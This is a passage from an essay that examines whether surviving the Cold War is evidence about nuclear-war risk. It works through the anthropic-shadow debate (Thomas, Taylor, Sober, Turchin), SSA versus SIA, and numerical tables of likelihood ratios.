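Others have been less cautious. Alexey Turchin and two anonymous co-authors list nuclear war among the catastrophes that people may have underestimated because of the anthropic shadow. Optimization Process opens *The anthropic principle* (2017) by complaining about friends who urge everyone to worry more about nuclear war and cite the "anthropic principle" as the reason. *Anthropics doesn’t explain why the Cold War stayed Cold*, which disputes the anthropic explanation, reports that it was the most popular answer to the question of why no nuclear war had happened.

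In its strong form, the argument is that survival is no evidence about the risk of nuclear war, because such a war would have left nobody to look back on it. In *Anthropics made easy?*, Stuart Armstrong says he asked seven people at or around an effective altruism conference whether surviving the Cold War is evidence that it was less dangerous. Five said it was not, which he thinks is wrong, though he admits he had not seen this himself until a few months earlier.

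Even if the strong form were correct, it would only return everyone to their prior estimate of the risk, so it would not be a reason to worry more. Anyone who uses the argument to justify alarm needs a separate reason to think the risk was high, such as the number of weapons or the failures of warning systems.

If there is such a reason, the shadow matters far more for nuclear weapons than for natural hazards, because a hidden danger on the scale of decades takes much less luck to survive and leaves much less time. Turchin and his co-authors show this with an imaginary catastrophe that sterilises planets like the Earth. If it has a half-life of 100 million years, meaning an even chance of striking in any period of that length, the Earth had only about a 1 in 35 trillion chance of surviving for 4.5 billion years. Yet it would still have an even chance of lasting another 100 million years,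 so the danger would hardly be urgent. If nuclear peace had a half-life of ten years, its chance of lasting the 64 years since the Cuban missile crisis would have been about 1 in 84, and there would be an even chance of war by 2036.

The weak form of the argument is that survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Jeff Kaufman's blog post *Anthropic Arguments and MAD* discusses mutually assured destruction, the theory that neither superpower would attack because both would be destroyed. He thinks a nuclear war would have killed billions but left many survivors. On his account, we oversample histories without a war roughly by the ratio of today's population to the population a war would have left. The closer those two populations are in size, the better the evidence that deterrence worked.

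The weak form also applies if a war might have killed everyone but might not. The series model gives a way to calculate this, taking each year since 1962 as a period and writing p for the annual risk of nuclear war. Among histories that still have people in them, the chance of 64 quiet years is

[(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p + pQ)]^64

The denominator is the same as in the Toba example, with the annual risk in place of P. The table shows how strongly the years without nuclear war favour an annual risk of 0.1 per cent over three higher ones, for different probabilities that humanity would survive a nuclear war.

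| Annual risk | Q = 1 | Q = 0.5 | Q = 0.1 | Q = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.8 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 3.7% (Russell's in 1963) | about 10 to 1 | 3.3 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 26% (95% within ten years) | over 100 million to 1 | about 30,000 to 1 | about 9 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

The Q = 1 column repeats the ordinary calculation, and the Q = 0 column gives the strong form of the argument. For values in between, the shadow greatly weakens the evidence but does not remove it. If a nuclear war had a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone, the quiet years would be almost no evidence against Russell's 1963 odds, but they would still be evidence of about 9 to 1 against a 95 per cent chance of war within ten years. The strong form therefore requires near certainty that no one would survive a nuclear war, and few of the early warnings went that far.

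### Toby Ord's position

The philosopher Toby Ord discusses the problem briefly in *The Precipice* (2020), his book on existential risk. He writes that, from what we know, selection effects do not seem to have distorted the historical record much. He adds that only a handful of papers address the subject and that some methodological issues remain unresolved.

Ord's reassurance is less well supported than his caution. The only paper he cites near that passage is by Ćirković and colleagues, who never argue that the distortion is small and think it very large for the deadliest events. A 2019 paper he wrote with Andrew Snyder-Beattie and others supports the reassurance better. As Turchin and his co-authors summarise it, selection does not affect the natural catastrophe rate for *Homo sapiens*, because there could have been earlier observers. They reply that observers of the relevant kind appeared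 only about fifty years ago. Either way, the 2019 paper is about natural catastrophes, so it does not show that the nuclear record is undistorted.

In December 2021 Ord discussed the risk of a nuclear exchange during the Cold War with Julia Galef on her podcast *Rationally Speaking*. Galef's probabilities seemed reasonable for each incident but too high when combined, given that no exchange had happened. An anthropic shadow could produce that mismatch, though neither of them mentioned it. Overestimating the probability for each incident could also produce it, and that explanation works even if a nuclear war would have left billions of people alive.

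## Why survival still counts as evidence

Before the term "anthropic shadow" existed, philosophers were debating whether a survivor can learn anything from having survived, using the examples of a fishing net and a firing squad.

### The fishing net and the firing squad

The dispute grew out of cosmology. Some physical constants seem to have just the values that life needs, and some people take this as evidence of a designer. In 2004 the philosopher of science Elliott Sober argued that it is not, because nobody could have observed constants that rule out life. He compared this to fishing with a net that catches only large fish.

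Suppose that either all the fish in a pond are longer than six inches or only half are. A net that catches long and short fish equally well brings up ten fish, all of them long. This catch was certain if all the fish are long and had a 1 in 1,024 chance if only half are, so it is strong evidence that all are long. If short fish slip through the net's holes, the same catch was certain under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

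The firing squad example comes from the philosopher John Leslie, who later wrote *The End of the World*. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all of them miss. The prisoner could dismiss this by saying that if they had hit him, he would not be there to wonder about it. Leslie thought this a poor response, because the prisoner ought to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose.

Sober took the other side. If fifty marksmen who are trying to kill have a one in a million chance of all missing, and marksmen who have agreed to miss are certain to, then for a bystander the prisoner's survival favours the agreement by a million to one. But on Sober's account the prisoner is like the fisherman with the bad net. If he observes anything after the shots, he must observe that he has survived, so the likelihood ratio for him is 1. Sober allowed that the prisoner might have other information that would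 help him interpret his survival.

Jonathan Weisberg replied in 2005 that Sober was confused about which facts to treat as background. A likelihood is the probability of the evidence given certain background facts. If the prisoner includes his survival among those facts, his most important piece of evidence can no longer count for anything. He should include only what he knew when the marksmen raised their rifles.

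Weisberg seems right that a prisoner who survives a firing squad can treat his survival as evidence that the marksmen missed on purpose. Otherwise a priest standing beside him could reach that conclusion and explain his reasons, and the prisoner would have to say they were good reasons for everyone present except himself. But the prisoner was alive before the shots and could have considered both outcomes in advance, which nobody could do for the constants of physics. A general defence of survival as evidence also has to cover people who owe their existence to the lucky escape.

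### From a coin to a volcano

Thomas, a philosopher at Oxford, offered such a defence in 2024. His main example, Supervolcano, simplifies the eruptions that Ćirković and colleagues imagined. One person lives on Earth in each generation until extinction. Before each generation there is a chance P of a huge eruption, and life has a chance Q of surviving each eruption. Jack, who lives many generations in, knows Q and wants to estimate P. He checks the geological record and finds that an eruption preceded, say, one generation in eleven. None of them ended life, since Jack is alive.

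Thomas argues that if the record is long enough, Jack should conclude that P is close to 1/11, just as he would if he had flipped a coin many times and got heads on one flip in eleven. Jack's situation differs from the coin flipper's in several ways, so Thomas introduces the differences one at a time and checks whether any matters.

The argument starts with a thought experiment called Ordinary Coin, in which Jacob flips a coin to measure its bias. Nobody disputes that if he gets ten heads in 110 flips, he should think the chance of heads is somewhere near 1/11.

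In Barking Dog, Jacob's dog Gemma watches the flips, and each time she sees heads there is a known chance, say 90 per cent, that she barks. This time the coin lands heads ten times and she never barks, which had a chance of one in ten billion. But given ten heads, that chance is the same whether the coin is fair or heavily biased, so her silence gives Jacob no further information about the coin. Heads correspond to eruptions and barks to fatal eruptions. The case answers the suspicion that an unlikely escape must distort the count of eruptions.

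In the next case, The Martians, lives are at stake. Mars has its own line of generations, which faces no risk of extinction. Jill, Jack's contemporary on Mars, learns the whole history of the Earth, including how often eruptions happened and that none was fatal. Unlike a bark, a fatal eruption would have reduced the number of people who ever live. Thomas thinks that Jill can ignore this difference and reason exactly as Jacob did, just as people estimating a coin's bias do not normally ask how many births depend on it.

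The last step compares Jack with Jill. Jill would have existed even if an eruption had killed everyone on Earth, so she could have found a dead planet in the record, which Jack could not. If the anthropic shadow distorts anything, it should therefore make Jack's estimate differ from Jill's.

### What the Martian and the Earthling both know

Thomas rejects the claim that Jack knows in advance that no eruption was fatal, while Jill has to find out. Jack knows it because he knows how eruptions work and that the Earth has had a person in every generation down to his own, and Jill knows the same things. Jack cannot work out by pure thought that he is an Earthling, since for all he could tell that way, he might have been Jill.

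Thomas then supposes that Jack and Jill know almost all the same things. Both know the rules governing eruptions and the value of Q, but not P. Both also know the history of both planets, how often eruptions struck, that Jack and Jill exist, and "I am either Jack or Jill". They differ only in that Jack knows "I am Jack" and Jill knows "I am Jill".

Learning "I am Jack" would be evidence about P only if it were more probable on some values of P than on others. But the shared evidence already includes the Earth's survival. Whatever P is, exactly two possibilities remain, and the natural view is that each has a probability of one half, so learning which one is true is no evidence about eruptions. Some philosophers of probability would allow Jack to weight the two possibilities unequally. Thomas thinks that would be irrational, and adds that even if it were allowed, Jack's position would give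 him no more reason to do it than Jill has.

So Jack and Jill should reach the same estimate, even if Jack could not have had different evidence. Thomas holds that what people ought to believe depends on the evidence they have, and that it is unimportant in itself that they could not easily have had other evidence.

### Two effects that cancel

If this is right, something must be wrong with the calculation that produced the factor of 5.5. Thomas accepts the arithmetic showing that if P is 1/2, survivors can expect to find eruptions in only about one generation in eleven. But Jack has to infer P from the frequency of eruptions, and to do that he also needs to count his survival as evidence.

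Thomas claims that humanity's long survival is evidence that events that might kill everyone are rare. But given that we survived, the record probably understates how common they are. According to Thomas, these two effects cancel, which leaves an estimate close to the frequency in the record.

The cancellation is easy to see in a short record. Suppose Jack belongs to the eleventh generation, one eruption has struck so far, and life had a 1 in 10 chance of surviving it. The table compares two possible chances of an eruption per generation, 1/2 and 1/11.

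| What Jack takes into account | Probability if P = 1/2 | Probability if P = 1/11 | Which it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fatal eruption in eleven generations | 0.14% | 39% | 1/11, by about 281 to 1 |
| Exactly one eruption, given that none was fatal | 39% | 9.9% | 1/2, by about 3.9 to 1 |
| Both together | 0.054% | 3.9% | 1/11, by about 72 to 1 |

Jack could have reached the ratio of seventy-two to one without thinking about survival. It is the same likelihood ratio as for someone who flips a coin eleven times and gets one head. The chance that the single eruption spared everyone was 1 in 10 whether eruptions are common or rare, so it cancels out of the ratio, as Gemma's silence did.

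The 5.5 comes from the middle row of the calculation. Taken alone, that row suggests that eruptions are far more common than the record shows. Thomas calls relying on it alone base-rate neglect, the mistake of updating on new evidence while leaving out the prior. Before Jack looks at the geological record, the fact that life has lasted eleven generations should already have moved him strongly towards a low value of P. A longer record would strengthen the evidence in the middle row, but it would strengthen the evidence from survival even more.

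It is unclear whether Ćirković and colleagues made this mistake, and Thomas says he finds their exact position hard to decipher. If they meant only that the average survivor sees too few eruptions, they were right, but it is a mistake to multiply a particular record by 5.5.

Thomas finds the same omission in the 2019 paper by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall. They took it as given that humans had survived long enough to become observers, and asked only what the time since then shows about the natural extinction rate. Once the earlier survival also counts as evidence, their correction disappears, and 200,000 years of human survival favour a rate of 1 in 100 million a year over one of about 1 in 14,000 by roughly a million to one.

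The argument also makes it unnecessary to use the age of the Earth, as Tegmark and Bostrom did. At 95 per cent confidence, their method gave an average gap of at least 2.5 billion years between vacuum decays. Thomas uses only the fact that no vacuum decay has reached us since the Big Bang, and gets at least 4.5 billion years.

### A better net, and a revolver at dinner

The appeal of the anthropic shadow comes mainly from the comparison with fishing, which Thomas thinks is misleading. The comparison works for a fisherman who picked up an arbitrary net. But if Sarah knows that her net was made by someone who knew the pond and wanted to catch every fish in it, the large holes are excellent evidence that the pond has no short fish. She still could not catch a short fish, but if there were any, the maker would have used a finer mesh.

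If every eruption is fatal, Jack is in Sarah's position, because he could not have found an eruption in his past. Once he knows that he belongs to a late generation, a record without eruptions gives him no further evidence. But the existence of a late generation is itself evidence about eruptions, just as the holes in the net are evidence about fish. If eruptions were common, people would almost certainly have died out by then.

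Dynomight illustrates this for a single person with a story about a revolver at a dinner. In a variation with invented numbers, the host puts two identical-looking six-chamber revolvers on the table, one loaded with one bullet and the other with five. A guest picks one at random, spins the cylinder, points the gun at an empty wine bottle and pulls the trigger. It clicks. The chance of a click was 5/6 with the safer gun and 1/6 with the other, so the guest should now be 83 per cent sure of holding the safer one.

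Suppose instead that the guest had pointed the gun at himself. If it had fired, he would not have been alive to reason about the result. But the probability of a click would still have depended only on how many chambers were empty, so the risk of dying would have raised the stakes without changing what he could infer from a click.

If the host makes the guest play again and lets him choose a gun, he should keep the one he has. He has a 72 per cent chance of surviving the second round if he keeps it and a 28 per cent chance if he swaps it for the other. If surviving the first round had taught him nothing, he would have no reason to prefer either gun. Over many such dinners, guests who treated their survival as evidence would survive more often than those who did not.

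### What this means for nuclear war

To apply the argument to the nuclear case, suppose that people had been living on Mars since 1945 with a good view of the Earth, and that any nuclear war would have killed everyone on Earth and nobody on Mars. By October 2026 the Martians have watched 64 years pass since the Cuban missile crisis without a nuclear war. They would have seen a war if one had happened, so the ordinary likelihood ratios hold for them.

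If Thomas is right, people on Earth should use the same numbers. The strong form of the shadow argument, which shrinks all those ratios to 1 to 1, is then wrong even if nuclear war is certain to cause extinction. The ordinary ratios would also apply if a war might or might not kill everyone. No war has happened, and the chance of 64 years without one is (1 − p)^64 whether a war would have killed a tenth of humanity or all of it. People who disagree about how deadly a war would be can therefore still agree on how much those years count as evidence.

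Humanity's survival to 1998 still counts as evidence against Russell's alarm. His critics can be told that anyone looking that year was bound to find humanity alive, but there also had to be someone left to look. That was half as likely if alarm was warranted as if calm was, so the likelihood ratio of alarm to calm is still 1 to 2.

The nuclear case is in one respect easier than the volcano case. A woman born in 1940 might think in 1962 that the annual risk of extinction by nuclear war is either 0.1 or 3.7 per cent, with equal probability. Like Leslie's prisoner, she was alive before the danger had run its course and could have predicted what each view implied. By 2026 she should give the higher figure a probability of about 9 per cent. Her granddaughter, born in 2000, owes her existence to the absence of a war. If the granddaughter may not use the years before her birth as evidence, she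 will end up more alarmed than her grandmother about the same weapons, on the same historical record, because she was born later, which is hard to justify.

None of this makes survival stronger than ordinary evidence. Thomas's conclusion that the true rate is close to the observed one holds for long records, and 64 years is a short one. The observed frequency of nuclear war over those years is zero, which is almost certainly below the true rate. Thomas points out that the same is true of a coin that lands tails a thousand times in a row, since the chance of heads cannot be lower than zero. Sixty-four years without nuclear war are not strong evidence against a risk of about 1 per cent a year, so an alarmist who feared that much does not need the anthropic shadow to defend that estimate.

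### Where the argument could fail

Thomas expects some controversy over the step from Barking Dog to the Martians. His reasoning depends on the principle that someone who knows an event has chance p should have confidence p that it will happen. This principle leads to problems when the event affects how many people will ever exist, even though it seems obvious.

In one thought experiment, a fair coin decides whether the world will contain ten people or a hundred. Jacob has lost his memory and knows only general facts about the world, not which person he is. He gives each outcome a probability of one half. Then he learns that he is Jacob. If he could equally well have been anyone, his chance of being Jacob was 1 in 10 in the small world and 1 in 100 in the large one, so he should now be about 91 per cent sure that he lives in the small world. His confidence can be 50 per cent before he learns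 who he is or afterwards, but not both.

Thomas thinks it should match afterwards, when Jacob is in the position everyone is normally in. Someone who insists on matching it beforehand will judge Jill's case differently. On that view, learning who she is would make her think histories with few people are more likely, and so that a dangerous Earth is more likely. This reasoning is close to the Doomsday Argument. It can be blocked, for instance by the self-indication assumption, which holds that one's own existence favours hypotheses with more people in them.

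Thomas replies that ordinary reasoning about chance should not depend on such matters. If it did, a mayor who tossed a coin to decide whether to build a new town, and who knew who she was, would have to think the toss slightly more likely to go against building, because then fewer people would be born. This is a good reason to prefer his principle, though not a proof. But even if the objection succeeds, it does not justify the anthropic shadow, because it would make Jill more pessimistic as well as Jack, and Jill can see everything that happened on Earth.

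Other critics reject the idea that observers need special rules. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, argues that the kind of inference Bostrom popularised applies to anything that has passed through an uncertain selection, and that treating it as peculiar to observers hides its assumptions and bypasses established methods of probability. The cases of the barking dog and the revolver support this view. But this does not by itself show that survival is good evidence. Selection can mislead people about things other than observers, as it did with the bombers, so we still have to ask how the case we are considering was selected.

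Thomas gives an example of how much the method of selection matters. David wants to know whether a Mediterranean diet is good for the heart, and he studies ten people on the diet who have all reached 100. If he went looking for centenarians, their long lives are almost no evidence, since he could have found ten even if the diet were quite unhealthy. If he chose ten people at random when they were young and all of them reached 100, their long lives are very good evidence.

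A single Earth, known to everyone and watched from Mars, is like the people David chose when they were young, since its survival is not why Jill has it as a neighbour. But suppose the universe contains a huge number of planets whose inhabitants have built nuclear weapons. However dangerous the weapons are, some of those planets will still have people 81 years later, and those people will all look back on a past without extinction. If we ought to think of ourselves as a sample from those people alone, we are like the centenarians David went looking for, and our survival shows almost nothing about the risk.

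That requires more than the existence of many planets, however. The sample also has to leave out the Jills, who can see dead neighbours as well as living ones, and everyone who lived at an earlier date on a planet that later died. It is hard to say why those people should not count, or even what "the same stage of history" means on another planet. It could mean 81 years after the first bomb or 4.5 billion years after the planet formed, and the choice of observers can change the answer.

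## How the answer depends on counting observers

People who reason about observation selection effects mostly use one of two rules, which differ on whether your own existence is evidence. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), which Bostrom developed in his 2002 book, you reason as if you were chosen at random from the observers who exist in your universe, or from a narrower set of them called the observer class. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), your existence favours hypotheses under which more observers exist.

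Jessica Taylor's blog post *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* explains the difference between SSA and SIA with two possible universes that are equally probable at the start. One will contain a billion people in total and the other a trillion. You learn that you are the 45,639,104th person ever born. Under SSA, your chance of having exactly that number was one in a billion in the small universe and one in a trillion in the large one, so you should favour the small one by 1,000 to 1, which is the Doomsday Argument. Under SIA, your existence first favours the large universe by 1,000 to 1, because it has a thousand times as many people. The two factors cancel, leaving even odds.

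Burock illustrates the difference between SSA and SIA with two examples about wolves. In the first, a forest contains either a pack of five wolves or a pack of ten, with equal probability, and someone is certain to show you a wolf either way. You learn nothing about the size of the pack from seeing it. In the second, both packs live in the forest and you spot a wolf at random, so it is twice as likely to belong to the larger pack. SSA treats your existence like the first case, and SIA treats it like the second.

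SSA and SIA each have a consequence that most people find hard to accept. SSA leads to the Doomsday Argument. SIA leads to the Presumptuous Philosopher, a case in which scientists have two equally well supported theories, one with a trillion observers in the universe and the other with a trillion trillion. A philosopher who relies on SIA can tell them, without any experiment, that the larger universe is a trillion times more probable. So it would be reassuring if both rules gave the same answer about the Cold War.

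### One Earth

In Taylor's model, the universe has one inhabited planet, which may or may not go through a cold war. The planet's latent risk, the chance that a cold war would end in extinction, is either 99 per cent or 10 per cent. The four combinations start out equally probable. A billion people live before the cold war and, unless it kills everyone, another billion live after it.

You find yourself living after a cold war. Under SSA, you first consider how often each kind of planet survives one. One in a hundred high-risk planets does, compared with 90 in a hundred low-risk planets. On every surviving planet half the people live after the war, so finding yourself among them doesn't change the comparison. The odds are 90 to 1 in favour of low risk, and the probability of high risk falls from 50 per cent to about 1.1 per cent.

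Under SIA, a planet that died out counts half as much as one that survived, because it has half as many people. Most of the planets that died out were high-risk, so the probability of high risk is only 43.6 per cent before you consider when you live. Finding yourself after the cold war then rules out all the planets that died out. The remaining planets have two billion people each, so SIA weights them equally, and the odds are again 90 to 1.

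Under the strong form of the shadow argument, the odds should have stayed at 1 to 1, but neither rule allows this. Taylor asks anyone who still believes the argument to state a rule for counting observers that is precise enough to use in other cases. Such a rule exists, but it works only in a much larger universe.

### Many Earths

Taylor remarks that adding more worlds tends to move the results towards those of SIA, but her post gives no figures. The calculations below extend her model and are not hers. Suppose the universe contains a huge number of Earths that all go through a cold war. The latent risk is either 99 per cent on all of them or 10 per cent on all of them, but each Earth survives or dies independently.

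For every hundred Earths in the high-risk universe, a hundred billion people live before the cold war and one billion after it. In the low-risk universe, the figures are a hundred billion and 90 billion. Under SIA, you weight each universe by the number of people in your position. The low-risk universe has 90 times as many, so the odds are still 90 to 1 in its favor.

Under SSA, with all human beings in the observer class, the strength of the evidence depends on the share of people who are in your position. In the high-risk universe, one person in 101 lives after the cold war, or about 1 per cent. In the low-risk universe, 90 in 190 do, or about 47 per cent. The odds fall to about 48 to 1, which is still strong evidence.

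If the observer class contains only people who live after the cold war, the share is 100 per cent in both universes. Under this full anthropic shadow, the odds are 1 to 1 and survival is no evidence.

The table shows how strongly survival favours low risk for different numbers of Earths.

| Earths in the universe | SIA | SSA, all humans | SSA, only people after the cold war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 to 1 | 90 to 1 | 90 to 1 |
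| 10 | 90 to 1 | 52 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 100 | 90 to 1 | 48 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 90 to 1 | 48 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

If there is only one Earth, its survival favours low risk by 90 to 1, even with the narrow class in the last column. Nobody belongs to that class if the Earth dies, so you must be in a universe where it survives, and such universes are 90 times more common when the risk is low. The shadow appears only when there are so many Earths that at least one is almost sure to survive even at 99 per cent risk. With ten Earths, the chance that any survives at that risk is still under 10 per cent.

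The answer also depends on whether every Earth has the same risk. Taylor gives the example of a universe with 100 high-risk worlds and 100 low-risk ones, where on average one high-risk world and 90 low-risk worlds survive a cold war. Since 90 out of every 91 surviving worlds are low-risk, a survivor should think their own planet is probably low-risk, even if only survivors count as observers. A common risk might be plausible if the unknown is how readily intelligent species fight each other, but it is much less plausible if the unknown is how well American and Soviet officers handled false alarms.

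So the strong form needs SSA, a very large number of Earths, a danger common to all of them, and an observer class that leaves out everyone who lived before the danger ended. Dropping any one of these assumptions restores most or all of the evidence from survival. Cosmologists may be right that the universe is large enough to contain many planets like ours, so the observer class is the assumption that most needs a defence.

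### Who belongs in the observer class

Alexey Turchin has suggested drawing the class narrowly, so that you count yourself as a sample only from people who think about anthropics, since nobody else is asking the question. Most of them began doing so in the 1990s or later, after the Cold War. He adds that a nuclear war would have hit university towns, leaving fewer such people today. On that view, even a war with many survivors could cast an anthropic shadow.

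Limiting the reference class to people who could ask the question has some appeal. A medieval farmer could not have wondered why the Cold War stayed cold, and it seems odd to treat yourself as someone who might have been that farmer. People who use the self-sampling assumption (SSA) also have another reason to want a flexible reference class. Thomas (2021) writes in *Doomsday and Objective Chance* that Bostrom relies on this flexibility to deal with several problems for his theory, including the Doomsday Argument.

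But if an observer class includes only people who have seen the evidence, any evidence becomes worthless. Suppose there are a vast number of laboratories, each with one coin. Either all the coins are fair or all of them have two heads. You toss yours ten times and get ten heads, which would normally favour two-headed coins by 1,024 to 1. With enough laboratories, though, some people will get ten heads even if every coin is fair. If your observer class includes only those people, everyone in it has seen ten heads on either hypothesis, so your result tells you nothing about your coin. Nobody would accept this in a laboratory, but the last column of the table is based on the same reasoning about the Cold War.

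Turchin's class is slightly broader, because it is defined by what people think about rather than what they survived. That makes it less arbitrary, but it also means that survival still counts as some evidence of low risk. Burock credits Brandon Carter with the first explicit statement of the anthropic principle, in 1974, and says that Robert Dicke anticipated it in 1961. Both dates fall within the Cold War. Suppose that, on a planet that survives its cold war, a hundred people think about anthropics afterwards for every one who did so before. Half of all such people would then live after a cold war in the high-risk universe, compared with 99 per cent in the low-risk one. The odds would be about 2 to 1 in favour of low risk, rather than 1 to 1. The answer therefore depends on the ratio of early to late philosophers, which seems a strange basis for estimating the danger of nuclear weapons.

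Russell's case is also awkward for this proposal. When he gave humanity an even chance of lasting another forty years, he was asking in advance the same question that someone in 1998 asks in hindsight. It is hard to see why his position in 1958 should not count as one that you might have occupied, unless the class is designed to exclude it.

Burock's complaint about special rules for observers applies here too. If you wake up beside a green ball, and you know that one group has three green balls and another has five thousand, you will suspect that it came from the larger group. You haven't been told how the ball was selected, but you would try to find out. With observers there may be nothing to find out, so we choose a reference class in place of a fact about selection. Because the conclusion changes from 48:1 to 1:1 depending on that choice, it is not a finding about nuclear war.

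### King George's siblings

Another objection is that the shadow argument proves too much. *Anthropics doesn’t explain why the Cold War stayed Cold* gives the example of King George VI, who had five siblings. You know he had five, so if he had had six, there would be no observer with exactly your knowledge, just as there would be none if humanity had gone extinct. If that explained why there was no nuclear war, it would also explain the number of his siblings and anything else you know.

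The post adds that this kind of answer is useless as an explanation. Someone just soaked by a sprinkler wants to know who turned it on, and it doesn't help to tell them that they wouldn't be asking if they were dry. Similarly, people who ask why the Cold War stayed cold want to know whether deterrence worked, whether they misjudged the risk, or whether the world was lucky. The post also asks why the first two world wars happened if our existence explains the absence of a third.

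Commenters on the post replied that the comparison overlooks how heavily the number of people who can ask about nuclear war depends on whether one happened, whereas the number who can ask about royal siblings hardly depends on how many siblings there were. One commenter imagined 101 people in dark rooms, 100 of them in a group labelled "no World War III" and one in a group labelled "World War III". A coin toss decides whether the experimenters clone the king a sibling, and everyone learns the result. If you hear that there is no clone, you learn nothing about your group, because everyone else hears the same. But the sizes of the groups still make it 100 to 1 that you are in the one without a war.

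The reply is right that the number of observers can matter, but this doesn't save the anthropic shadow argument. In the dark rooms example both groups exist, as do the two wolf packs in one forest. On a single Earth, the war either happened or didn't, and SSA and SIA both give the ordinary odds. The George VI objection still leaves a demand for consistency, because anyone who treats their survival as background knowledge rather than evidence has to explain why they don't treat everything else they know the same way. They could appeal to a narrow observer class, but the laboratory coins example shows how badly that works in other cases.

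### Plans made before the danger

Christopher King argues that shadow reasoning is reflectively inconsistent, meaning that someone who thought about it in advance would not want to follow it later. He imagines that people who die in a catastrophe go on watching the world as ghosts but cannot affect it. Such ghosts don't change the results of anyone's choices, so the best plan is the same with or without them. But in the world with ghosts no observers are missing, so everyone sees how each danger turned out and can learn from it in the ordinary way.

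A numerical example, again using Taylor's model with one Earth, shows what goes wrong for somebody who reasons differently. Suppose the survivors of the cold war will face another one with the same latent risk, which they can avoid by giving up 30 per cent of the value of their future. Before the first cold war, a planner has to write instructions for them. Out of 100 high-risk and 100 low-risk histories, one high-risk and 90 low-risk histories will have survivors who can read the instructions. If they all avoid the second cold war, they keep the equivalent of 91 × 0.7, or about 64 full futures. If they all take the risk, the high-risk history has a 1 per cent chance of surviving again and the low-risk histories each have a 90 per cent chance, which gives about 81 full futures, so the planner should tell them to take the risk.

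Survivors who treat their survival as evidence will agree with the planner. They give high risk a probability of 1.1 per cent, so they put the chance of extinction in the second cold war at about 11 per cent, and it isn't worth giving up 30 per cent to avoid that. Survivors who believe in the full shadow still give high risk a probability of 50 per cent. They put the chance of extinction at about 55 per cent, so they give up the 30 per cent. They disagree with the planner even though the planner may be one of them at a younger age, with the same values and the same model of the world.

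This argument doesn't cover people born after the Cold War, who never had a chance to plan for it and so can't break a promise to their younger selves, though the example of the woman born in 1940 and her granddaughter shows how odd it would be to give this much weight. More seriously, the argument assumes a planner who wants to save as many futures as possible. In a universe with many Earths, a planner might instead care only about how well the surviving planets do on average. Survivors who take the risk keep an average of 1 per cent of their future in the high-risk universe and 90 per cent in the low-risk one. If the two universes get equal weight, the average is about 46 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for paying, so this planner would tell survivors to pay and would be acting as if the shadow were real. Few people would want to ignore how many planets survive, but doing so isn't inconsistent.

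### Matching belief to chance

As Taylor points out, SSA and SIA agreed about the single Earth only because every surviving planet in her model had the same population. Equal populations are unlikely if a high-risk planet remains dangerous after its cold war. Suppose a high-risk planet that survives its cold war has two billion people over its whole history, while a low-risk one has eleven billion, and you know your place in the order of births. Under SSA, the chance of having that exact place is one in two billion on the high-risk planet and one in eleven billion on the low-risk one, so the odds of 90 to 1 for low risk shrink to about 16 to 1. If the low-risk planet had more than 180 billion people, SSA would favour high risk. Under SIA, the odds stay at 90 to 1 in both cases.

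This is the Doomsday Argument, not the anthropic shadow, because the effect comes from the size of the future and would arise even if the past had held no dangers. But it could support alarm about nuclear weapons just as well, so it matters whether the argument is sound.

Thomas blocks this inference with his principle that belief should match known chances once you know who you are. His earlier paper applies the principle directly to extinction. Suppose there is an even chance that humanity dies out early, after 100 billion people have lived, and an even chance that it lasts until 100 quadrillion have. You learn that you are the 70 billionth. On his principle, early extinction still has a probability of one half. Someone who matched belief to chance before learning their place would have to become almost certain of early extinction, because being the 70 billionth person is a million times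 more probable in the short history.

The same choice can turn small risks into near certainties. With the same two populations, if everyone knew that the chance of early extinction was only 1 per cent, someone who matched belief to chance before knowing who they were would end up about 99.99 per cent sure of early extinction. They would have to reach this conclusion whether the threat was an asteroid, a virus or a nuclear war, even if they agreed with everyone else about its chance. That is a good reason to prefer Thomas's side of the choice when judging whether nuclear alarm was warranted.

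Thomas's side also has an odd consequence. If you should give the long history a probability of one half after learning your place in the order of births, then before learning it you should have favoured the long history by about a million to one. Thomas admits that this confidence would be ridiculous, but he argues that a person who has no idea who, where or when they are is already in a ridiculous position.

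Thomas's formal results cover only known chances, and nobody knows the chance that the latent risk of the Cold War was high. But he suggests that judgements of plausibility usually work the same way. One way to judge a theory's plausibility is to ask what an angel in heaven would think of it before looking out at the universe, and even the angel knows where he is. Someone who starts out calling high and low latent risk equally plausible is probably assuming that they know who they are.

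Unlike SSA, this approach doesn't need an observer class, since it treats every way of locating yourself in the world alike. It runs into difficulty if the universe is so large that it contains exact copies of you, because you could never work out from your evidence which copy you are. Thomas reluctantly concludes that you should favour hypotheses in proportion to the number of copies of you they lead you to expect. This is close to the Presumptuous Philosopher's reasoning, but it doesn't change the probabilities of ordinary coin tosses, so long as the tosses don't affect how many copies of you there are.

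The same rule applies to the case of many Earths. If all the copies of you live after a cold war, the low-risk universe contains 90 times as many of them as the high-risk one, so the odds are 90 to 1 in favor of the low-risk universe. Martian astronomers watching a single Earth would reach the same odds.

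## Nuclear wars that would have left survivors

The calculations about counting observers have mostly assumed that a nuclear war would have killed everyone. If a war in 1962 had instead killed half of humanity, the survivors and their descendants would know about it, and many of them would now think that more people should have listened to Russell. Because there would have been people to record such a war, its absence from our history is ordinary evidence about how likely it was.

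*Against Anthropic Shadow*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an imaginary planet where catastrophes strike at random. Nobody dies in them, but each one has some chance of permanently turning the sky from blue to green. People who still see a blue sky after a million years will, on average, find fewer catastrophes in their records than the true rate would produce. They can ignore this bias for the same reason that Jack can in Thomas's volcano case. A nuclear war that left most people alive would be much more like the sky turning green than like human extinction.

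The formula that Ćirković and colleagues derived supports this. Their overconfidence factor was 5.5 for an eruption that had a probability of 0.5 and that humanity had a 1 in 10 chance of surviving. If the chance of survival is 9 in 10 instead, the factor is only about 1.06, and it can't exceed about 1.11 (1 ÷ 0.9) however rare the catastrophe is.

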